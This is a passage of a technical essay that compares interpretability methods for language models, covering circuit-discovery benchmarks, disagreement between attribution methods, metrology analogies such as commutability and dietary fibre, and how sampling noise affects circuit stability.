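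One can dispute whether the −10 is a mistake. Changing only the age in the model's input changes its output, so a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs age on the list. Haufe and colleagues object mainly to what people infer from the score, for example that age is a risk factor, or that a hiring model discriminates because it gives weight to a protected attribute.

The dispute also affects how to interpret EXACT's results, because its known answer describes the data, not the trained classifier. Clark and colleagues accept that a classifier may use only some of the informative pixels, and the share-of-importance score allows for that. But if the classifier relies on a background pixel, an attribution method scores lower for reporting it.

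### What metrology asks of a reference material

Metrologists require more of a reference material than a known right answer. Every copy must have the same value (homogeneity), and the value must not drift over time (stability). To check whether a method is right, laboratories also need an assigned value with a stated uncertainty. If they want to apply conclusions from the material to ordinary samples, it must also be commutable.

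Homogeneity is easy for a built model, as long as the prompts travel with the weights.

Stability is less simple. A model's weights don't decay, but its name can be reused for a different model. Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model, following Gupta and colleagues closely, and labeled its results column "InterpBench", so a score on "the InterpBench IOI model" could refer to either group's network. A version number and a checksum would identify which one was used. A public answer key can also become less useful as developers tune their methods to it, which is a good reason for EXACT to keep its test data and labels on its own servers.

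The assigned value is the list of edges in the built-in circuit. It has no stated uncertainty, but the ablation results suggest that it needs one. A useful certificate would give the ablation under which the circuit is valid, how well the circuit performs alone under that ablation, and which edges are doubtful. The certificate needs to include the ablation because the correct circuit can change with it, as Miller and colleagues found for the compiled "x" model.

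### Commutability

A correct assigned value is not enough, as an example from clinical chemistry shows. Hospital laboratories measure albumin, the main protein in blood plasma, with dyes that change colour when they bind to it. Two common dyes, bromocresol green and bromocresol purple, give similar results on human blood, although green usually gives slightly higher values. But purple binds much more weakly to albumin from cattle.

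Suppose a laboratory checks both dyes on a control made from cattle serum, with a correctly assigned value of 40 grams per litre. The numbers are invented.

| Sample | True value | Green dye | Purple dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's serum | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Control from cattle serum | 40 | 41 | 28 |

On the control, the purple dye reads 30% too low. If the laboratory corrected patients' results for this, it would report 57 for a patient whose true value is 40. The control is not commutable for these two methods, because their results relate to each other differently on the control than on patients' samples.

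To test a control for commutability, laboratories measure samples from a few dozen patients with two methods and plot one set of results against the other. They fit a line and draw a band around it that should contain 95% of results from further patients. If the control's results fall inside the band, they treat it as commutable for those two methods. The test doesn't require knowing any sample's true value.

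In interpretability, ordinary trained models correspond to the patient samples and built models to the control material. The small gradients in InterpBench models could affect EAP as cattle albumin affects the purple dye. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that methods which fail on it will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That inference requires the built models to be commutable with ordinary ones. EAP did worst on the 16 InterpBench models, but on the IOI task in GPT-2 small its circuits match the model's behaviour as closely as EAP-IG's do.

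### Do built and trained models rank methods alike?

No published study has tested built models for commutability in this way, but two sets of results allow a rough check. Arad and colleagues list scores for five methods on both a built IOI model and GPT-2 small. The scores for the built model are AUROC over edges, as Mueller and colleagues confirm. The scores for GPT-2 small are CMD, the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's, where lower is better.

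| Method | AUROC, built model | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP with values from corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation between the methods' performance on the built model and on GPT-2 is about −0.2, so methods that did well on the built model did not tend to do well on GPT-2. The method in last place on the built model ties for first on GPT-2.

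This is a warning rather than a finding, because with five methods only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant. The correlation changes to +0.15 on Mueller and colleagues' private test prompts, where the top method's CMD is 0.02 instead of 0.03 and the CMDs of two other methods shift slightly. Across all ten methods that they ran on both models, the correlation is −0.03, or +0.35 without exact activation patching. The AUROC figures are also noisy. Random scores should average 0.5, but their random baseline got 0.44, a larger error than most gaps between neighbouring methods in the table.

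The two columns also measure different things. CMD favours methods that use values from corrupted prompts, as its own test does, while AUROC scoring involves no ablation. The mismatch could therefore come from this difference in scoring, even if the built model were perfectly commutable.

The most puzzling result is for exact activation patching, which has the best CMD of the ten methods on GPT-2 (0.02) but the worst AUROC on the built model (0.28). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that patching edges one at a time misses interactions. But a noisy method should score near 0.5, the same as guessing. At 0.28, the method tended to rank edges in the built-in circuit below edges outside it, and neither explanation obviously accounts for that.

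Geng and colleagues come closer to a real test because they used the same score on both kinds of model. They ran four methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in ordinary language models, keeping circuits the same size within each task. The table gives the percentage of matching answers, or of valid answers for the year-completion task. The first column is the average for the ten InterpBench models.

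| Method | Built models | IOI | Completing a year | Python documentation | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 86.7 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
| ACDC | 97.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| Edge probing | 98.2 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 |

EAP-IG came first on all ten built models, but on only one of the four ordinary tasks. Edge probing averaged 98% on the built models but only 33% on acronyms. The acronym circuits consist of whole attention heads instead of edges, which may have lowered its score. Some of the other reversals are trivial, such as the 0.1-point gap between edge probing and EAP-IG on completing a year. EAP's low average comes mostly from two of the built models, where it scored 59% and 26%. It scored between 96% and 100% on the other eight, so some built models may be commutable for EAP while others are not.

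To settle the matter, a study would have to vary only how the models were made. Researchers could choose about twenty tasks and train several ordinary and several built networks of the same architecture on each. They would run every method with the same prompts and the same ablation, and score all the circuits by CMD, which doesn't require a known circuit. For each pair of methods, they would plot one method's CMD against the other's on the ordinary networks, draw the 95% band, and check whether the built networks fall inside it. If EAP's CMD were usually 0 to 0.06 higher than EAP-IG's on ordinary networks and 0.25 higher on built ones, the built networks would not be commutable for that pair. Even if the built networks were commutable, about one in twenty would fall outside the band by chance.

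Gupta and colleagues have done a small part of this. They compared ordinary networks with networks of the same architecture built to have a known mechanism, running ACDC on both at a range of thresholds and measuring the accuracy that remained after pruning. Over five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for compiled ones. These correlations measure how similarly the networks respond to one method, but commutability concerns the relation between two methods. Even a complete study on small networks would not show whether the result holds for large language models, which nobody can yet build with a known mechanism.

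### Other valid circuits in a built model

A model built to contain a known circuit may also contain others that work just as well. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG 30 times on each of their ten InterpBench models, using different prompts. It returned 30 different circuits on nine of the models and 25 on the tenth. All were the same size as the built-in circuit, and on every model they matched the full model's answers, on average, at least as often as the built-in circuit did. Scoring them by their overlap with the built-in circuit would count errors in nearly all of them.

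Supporters of built models can reply that these circuits may differ only in edges that hardly matter. To make the built-in circuits run, Geng and colleagues had to keep every component's outgoing connections, many of which may carry nothing the task needs. A method that swapped some of these for other edges the task doesn't need would show less overlap without getting the mechanism wrong. Gupta and colleagues allow for a related ambiguity by scoring attention heads as wholes, because their training does not determine how a head works internally.

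Researchers could check this directly by replacing the values on the built-in edges that a method left out. If the full model's answers stay the same even when they replace all of those values at once, leaving the edges out was not an error.

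## The view that the methods answer different questions

If two methods measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong. Some researchers think that interpretability methods usually measure different quantities, and that much of their disagreement therefore involves no error.

### Two inputs, three correct scores

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, both equal to 1, and each has a baseline of 0. The model computes either A AND B, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, or A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is. One way to score an input is to remove it, by setting it to 0 while the other stays at 1, and measure how far the output falls. Another is to start with both inputs at the baseline, restore one to 1, and measure how far the output rises.

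| Score of each input | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when it is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in output when it alone is restored | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the other two scores. An input that joins first adds what restoring it alone would add, and an input that joins second adds what removing it would take away.

Every number in the table is correct. Removing an input shows whether the model needs it when the other input is present, and restoring an input shows whether it is enough by itself. Shapley values divide the total change of 1 between the two inputs, but they are the same for AND and OR. The other scores don't add up to the total change (the removal scores, for example, add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR).

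Gradient methods follow the same pattern. Writing AND as AB and OR as A + B − AB defines both for inputs between 0 and 1. Gradient times input then gives the removal scores, and integrated gradients give the Shapley values.

### What attribution methods approximate

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common attribution methods all do a version of the same thing. Each fits a linear model to the real one over a set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood, and reports the coefficients. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the misfit:

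- The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a variant of LIME for continuous data) add random noise to the input.
- Integrated gradients and gradient times input shrink the whole input towards zero, the latter by a vanishingly small amount.
- LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features off, with different weights on the possible combinations.

They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear model for all inputs. This rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, unless the model is itself linear, but it is little help in explaining any particular disagreement. They construct the second neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone using the explanation.

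Their experiments are more informative. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, altering those features should hardly change the prediction. The methods that shrink the input or switch features off did best when the features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. In both tests, the methods that did best were those whose own neighbourhood resembled the alteration.

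The baseline matters in the same way. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) sort methods into four groups by what their scores measure, and point out that changing the baseline changes the question. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 to its output for each year of age, and the person is 60 when the average is 50. Age contributes 30 against a baseline of zero and 5 against a baseline of the average. In simulations with known effects, Koenen and Wright found that the groups mostly agreed after standard preprocessing, although some methods still got the known effects wrong. One likely reason for the agreement is that standardising a feature moves its average to zero, which makes these two baselines the same.

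Even "the Shapley value" can refer to two quantities. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature A, and feature B always equals A. Both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. A researcher who fills in missing features at random, ignoring the known ones, gets 0.5 for A and 0 for B. A researcher who fills them in consistently with the known ones gets 0.25 for each, because knowing B reveals A. The first calculation shows which features the model uses, and the second shows which features carry information about its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless researchers report how they filled in missing features. It also argues that depending on a baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution.

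### What a patching score depends on

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that would answer a question, and an estimator is a procedure for approximating it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to argue that "circuit" can refer to different estimands in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. For activation patching, at least three choices change the estimand.

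One is the corrupted prompt, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. Here are three of them, adapted to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Sally gave | Whether any name is repeated |
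| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Which name is the answer, but not its position |

A head that carries only the position of the answer would matter under the middle corruption and score zero under the last. The total effect to be explained should also be about twice as large under the last two corruptions, because they should reverse the logit difference, whereas the "Sally" prompt only removes it.

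Patching can also go in either direction. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and shows which components are necessary to maintain the model's behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and shows which components are sufficient to restore it. These correspond to removing and restoring in the toy example, so noising finds both inputs of an AND and denoising finds both inputs of an OR.

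Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, since restoring the head does nothing while "Peace" is still missing.

Real networks seem to contain both arrangements. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran discovery methods on GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising. They labelled edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER, meaning that they contribute independently. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a second AND edge made little further difference, removing one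 OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

In the IOI circuit, AND edges mostly came from heads with different jobs and OR edges from heads with the same job. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name feed the same later head and seem interchangeable. The disagreement between noising and denoising therefore carries information about how components combine. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the AND and OR labels.

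However, the labels depend on the procedure as well as the model. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges are labelled AND, so Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the two circuits about equal in size. The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges also vary with the discovery method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EAP and edge pruning gave far fewer OR edges.

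Real backups are also only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would score about 0.6 under noising, instead of the 0 expected from a perfect OR.

The third choice is the output measure. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally has no effect on the logit difference, but it makes both names more probable relative to all other words. The change in probability also depends on the starting point. If only two words are possible, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right one to 88% if it starts at 50%, and to 99.8% if it starts at 98.2%. Two researchers using different measures can therefore rank the same heads differently without either making a mistake.

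The same confusion arises in research that traces a model's behaviour to its training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) attributes disagreement there mostly to researchers studying different counterfactuals, and much less to the quality of their estimators.

### Dietary fibre

In metrology, a quantity is called a method-defined measurand if its definition includes the procedure used to measure it. Dietary fibre has long been an example. According to *On defining dietary fibre* (2003), the widely accepted definitions referred to physiology, but in practice scientists and regulators tended to treat the laboratory procedure as the definition.

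Different procedures count different things. NutraIngredients' *The bigger picture* (2014) explains that the older Prosky method for measuring fibre misses most resistant starch (starch that escapes digestion) and some indigestible sugars such as raffinose, while the newer McCleary method counts them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a portion of food contains 8 grams of cellulose and similar fibre, 3 grams of resistant starch and 2 grams of raffinose. If the Prosky method detects 1 gram of the starch, it gives 9 grams of fibre and the McCleary method gives 13, even if both laboratories follow their procedures correctly. Adding a separate measurement of resistant starch to correct the Prosky result gives 12 grams, with 1 gram counted twice.

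An ACDC circuit is method-defined in this sense, because its edges depend on the threshold and the order of testing, and there is no standard outside the procedure for which edges ACDC should have kept. An edge's patching score, by contrast, has a definite value once researchers have fixed the prompt pairs, the direction and the output measure, so several estimators can be used to approximate it, and some may be inaccurate.

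If those choices are left open, the score has definitional uncertainty. JCGM defines this as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured, and notes that it is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. In the toy example, "the importance of A" for AND could be anything from 0 to 1. Metrologists who know only the limits of a value often treat everything between them as equally likely, which here gives a standard uncertainty of 1/√12, or about 0.29. More data will not reduce this uncertainty, but defining "importance" as the drop in output when A is removed reduces it to zero.

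### Matching the questions before comparing the answers

The practical rule is to state the question first and compare only methods that aim to answer it. For feature attribution, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a check in four steps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features.
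3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after the first three steps.

A version for circuits would use the same prompt pairs, direction of patching, output measure and division of the model into edges for every method, and compare each fast method with exact activation patching. This is a fair test of EAP and its variants because they all approximate patching scores, so the weak match that Syed and colleagues found for EAP was a real approximation error.

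EAP and ACDC are harder to compare, even on identical prompts, because ACDC's earlier deletions affect its later tests. Chen, Yang and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. Under noising, EAP found neither edge. That is correct for edges patched one at a time, but a circuit built from these scores would fail. ACDC deleted whichever edge it tested first and then had to keep the other.

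### Users who want one answer

A doctor or loan officer may reasonably want a single answer to "why did the model do this?" and have no interest in choosing between estimands. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods may measure different things, but argues that complementary views must still yield usable guidance in a clinic, and that more methods only create ambiguity if there is no way to resolve conflicts between them.

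Sometimes a single answer exists but can't be expressed as a single number. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. The guarantor scores 0 when the method removes it and 1 when the method restores it. "Either one would have been enough" explains these apparently contradictory scores, and most applicants would understand it.

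For complicated models, such a summary may not exist. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common explanations of single predictions reveal nothing about a model beyond the prediction itself, unless the model is known to be simple or robust to small changes.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. This could help someone choosing which model to deploy, but it cannot explain a model already in use. The training may also restrict what the model can compute. In the toy example, removing and restoring give the same score only if the inputs do not interact, so a model trained to make the two scores agree could compute neither AND nor OR.

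A more serious objection is that this view can make methods impossible to refute. Any procedure correctly answers the question "what does this procedure output?", so a defender can explain away every conflict by redefining the question afterwards. Han and colleagues offer a test that a method can fail. If the model is linear, the explanation should return its weights. With continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. But a defender of integrated gradients can reply that users want to know a feature's contribution, not its weight, so the test settles the matter only for people who have already said they want the weights.

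The history of dietary fibre suggests a better safeguard. McCleary (2003), in *Dietary fibre analysis*, recounts that scientists recognised that resistant starch and indigestible oligosaccharides (short sugar chains) behave like fibre in the body, which forced them to re-examine the definition and then the methods. The older procedure still measured the same thing, but that was no longer quite what people wanted to know. An interpretability method can be found inadequate in the same way if researchers judge the question it answers by its use, for example by whether a score predicts what happens when an engineer removes a component.

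### Conflicts that remain

Methods sometimes disagree even when they answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues ran variants of EAP on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a larger and newer model than GPT-2 small. Four of their runs used the same data, kind of patching and way of combining scores across prompts, so they estimated the same quantities. Méloux and colleagues compared each circuit with the median circuit of seven runs, not pair by pair, but their figures still allow some pairwise conclusions.

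For subject-verb agreement, the median circuit was itself one of the four, a 25-edge circuit from the version of EAP-IG that blends embeddings. It shared 15 edges with EAP's 18-edge circuit, giving a Jaccard index of 0.54. Most of EAP's circuit therefore lay inside the larger one, and much of the apparent conflict is a difference in size.

The year-completion task shows a real conflict. The version of EAP-IG that blends embeddings found 16 edges, all in the 28-edge median circuit. The version that blends activations found 17 edges, only 4 of them in that circuit. The two versions can therefore share at most 4 edges, for a Jaccard index of no more than 0.14, although each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts.

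At least one version must have ranked many edges wrongly, unless the true scores of those edges are almost equal. Together, the two circuits contain 29 to 33 distinct edges. Patching those edges exactly would take about 60 model runs for each prompt pair and would show which version's estimates were closer to the true scores.

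## The view that disagreement is mostly noise

A circuit found on a few hundred prompts is an estimate, and another few hundred prompts would give a somewhat different one. Some researchers think this variation explains much of the disagreement between methods, because how closely a method's results agree across sets of prompts limits how closely they can agree with another method's results.

For scores, this limit has an exact form. Suppose that each method's scores consist of a stable part plus independent random error. Then

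observed correlation = correlation of the stable parts × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between each method's own scores on two separate samples. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the two methods cannot correlate above 0.55 even when their stable parts are identical. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then mean that the stable parts correlate at 0.91.

### How well one method agrees with itself

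Méloux and colleagues did the main study of this question. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, year completion and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, picking at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They found a circuit on each sample and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They then did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

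To see where the variation starts, they also patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, for IOI and year completion. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was typically about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

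Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal for any one edge is weak compared with the noise. That is true of a single prompt, but researchers average over many prompts, and the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose two edges on either side of the cut-off have true averages of 0.11 and 0.10, with independent errors.

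| Standard deviation across prompts | Wrong order with 100 prompts | Wrong order with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (similar to exact effects) | 8% | almost never |
| 0.10 (similar to EAP) | 24% | 1.3% |

A real circuit has many edges close to its cut-off, so some of them will change places even when each error is unlikely.

These are the average Jaccard indices that Méloux and colleagues found between pairs of circuits.

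| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year completion, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year completion, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
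| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages cover different cases because verb agreement had no paraphrases. Over the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Oddly, resampling a dataset disturbs the circuit more than replacing the dataset. For IOI on Llama, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts with bootstrap samples, but on only 15% with new datasets. Two bootstrap samples of a given size differ about as much as two fresh samples of that size, so the first two columns should be similar if the datasets were equal in size and kind. Evidently the datasets weren't. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. The comparison can't establish this if the columns are based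 on different kinds of data.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method's settings. The table shows all seven of their runs on Llama Instruct, including the two EAP-IG runs that conflicted on year completion. Each cell gives the number of edges in the circuit, then the circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit of the seven. "Median" in the first column means they combined an edge's scores across prompts using the median instead of the sum.

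| Settings | Year completion | IOI | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, corrupted values | 23; 0.42 | 3; 0.29 | 18; 0.54 |
| EAP-IG blending activations, corrupted values | 17; 0.10 | 12; 0.13 | 24; 0.53 |
| EAP-IG blending embeddings, corrupted values | 16; 0.57 | 7; 0.18 | 25; 1.00 |
| The same, median | 10; 0.09 | 6; 1.00 | 21; 0.84 |
| EAP-IG blending embeddings, average values | 28; 1.00 | 7; 0.18 | 24; 0.96 |
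| The same, averages by token position | 33; 0.30 | 6; 1.00 | 22; 0.81 |
| Gradient at the clean and corrupted prompts only | 16; 0.42 | 9; 0.07 | 16; 0.58 |

Some of these overlaps are very low, and Méloux and colleagues infer that the variants of EAP pick out different artefacts of noisy scores. But even the largest circuit in the table contains less than 0.01% of Llama-3.2-1B's edges, which number about 387,000 when counted in the same way as GPT-2 small's 32,491. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits a hundred times denser than these.

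With so few edges, the index depends on one or two of them. In the IOI column, the circuits with 3, 7 and 12 edges each share exactly two edges with the six-edge median circuit, and their scores range from 0.29 to 0.13 only because their sizes differ. In a more extreme case, from the base Llama model, an IOI circuit with 448 edges has a Jaccard index of 0.016 with the seven-edge median circuit. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the larger circuit must contain all seven edges, even though the score looks like almost no agreement.

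Most of the circuits are also unfaithful. The IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of prompts, and the verb agreement circuits did so on 73–76%. Their instability is therefore poor evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

Still, unfaithfulness doesn't explain all the instability. On both Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for year completion matched the full model's answer on 79% of prompts but overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42. The circuits for verb agreement overlapped more, by 0.66 to 0.69, even though they matched on only 20–25% of prompts. The year-completion circuits are better evidence for the noise view, although they too were probably very small.

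Another experiment replaced the corrupted prompt with random noise added to the clean prompt's embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the circuits changed as the noise grew, and the Jaccard index varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of around 0.2. The change in circuits is not sampling error, because weak and strong noise test which components carry the effects of small and large changes to the input, and those components may legitimately differ.

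### A threshold for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes under resampling. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if it has an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

The recommendation to report stability is sound, but the threshold is hard to apply to circuits of different sizes. Two equally large circuits reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges. Two 900-edge circuits can therefore pass with 100 differing edges each, but two eight-edge circuits fail if they differ in one edge each. Very dense circuits can reach 0.8 by chance, as two random circuits would if each held 89% of a model's edges. Of the eight combinations of task and model in the bootstrap experiment, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, and its circuit has just one edge.

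A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model uses across tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured consistency across prompts by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, with six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG, components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

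Circuits made of individual neurons showed the reverse pattern. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up a median of 3.9% of each circuit, but ablating them hurt their own task far more than other tasks. A stability threshold would favour the component circuits, which reveal less about how the model does any particular task.

### Reducing the noise in the scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is the change when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is the variation across prompts in how closely a single circuit matches the full model.

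To reduce resampling variance, they propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a sender's output, from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, by the average gradient along the way. CEAP instead multiplies the change within each step by the gradient at that step, and adds up the products:

g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(aₖ − aₖ₋₁),

where a₀ is the sender's output on the corrupted prompt, aₖ its output on the clean prompt, and each g the gradient at the start of a step. The two methods agree if the sender's output changes at a steady pace. If it doesn't, EAP-IG gives too much weight to gradients from steps where the output hardly moved.

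Wu and colleagues construct a case with two edges that contribute separately to the output. It amounts to the following three steps.

| | First edge | Second edge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the sender's output at each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| EAP-IG score | 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| CEAP score | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |
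| True effect of patching | 0.67 | 1 |

EAP-IG ranks the wrong edge first. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, but the proof does not cover edges that interact, such as those feeding an AND or an OR.

They compared the two methods on four models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the three tasks Méloux and colleagues used. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found circuits separately for each sentence template, and computed the overlap between samples. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but were not consistently more faithful. Four samples give only a rough measure of variance. The theorem concerns the order of the scores, not how much they vary, so it does not by itself explain the improvement in overlap.

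Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's effect and the full model's, divided by the full model's effect. This value becomes huge when the full model's effect is close to zero, as with the outlying ratios that Miller and colleagues found. In one example, most prompts had low values but one reached about 20. The many minor edges outside the circuit also account for a larger share of the total effect on prompts where that effect is small. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to add up effects over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did for the hand-found IOI circuit.

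### When rephrasing changes the computation

Rephrasing variance is different, because the model may process differently worded prompts in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template. They overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups, a pattern that random error in the scores would not produce.

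One pair of prompts suggests a reason. The first is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version is about one senator. The second is the fragment "The teachers the parent", and its corrupted version changes "parent" to "parents". Wu and colleagues ran each prompt with its own circuit and with the other prompt's circuit. They scored each run by taking the probability of verbs in the correct form and subtracting the probability of verbs in the wrong form.

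| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch … | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

In the second prompt, the word that changes is the last one, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the first, attention heads have to move it there from earlier in the sentence. The model therefore probably needs different edges for the two prompts, even though a linguist would call both subject-verb agreement.

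The score of −0.22 shows that the borrowed circuit failed to transfer to the second prompt. Wu and colleagues say that the circuit pushed that prompt in the wrong direction, but the score doesn't show this. Everything outside the circuit carries values from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably score below zero as well.

They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have very few nonzero weights and tend to have smaller circuits, use the same circuit for every template. On a task about closing quotation marks in Python code, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense one, so sparsity did not make the circuits overlap more.

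*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports similar results for other tasks. It compares variants of IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding, where the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must recall what a given box contains. For circuits with 5% of the edges, the mean overlap between variants of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, against about 0.03 expected by chance. One entity-binding experiment on Qwen2.5-7B varied only the position of the relevant box in a list of eight. Circuits for the fifth and sixth positions overlapped by 0.76, and those for the first and eighth by only 0.41, a decline with distance that sampling noise alone would not produce.

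The study also checked whether a circuit found on one variant works on another, allowing for noise. It resampled the test prompts twice, measured how far a circuit's faithfulness differed between the two samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. A transfer counted as a failure only if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the 95th percentile of these differences. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points.

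| Result for 136 pairs of variants | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one transfers | 86 |
| Neither transfers | 7 |

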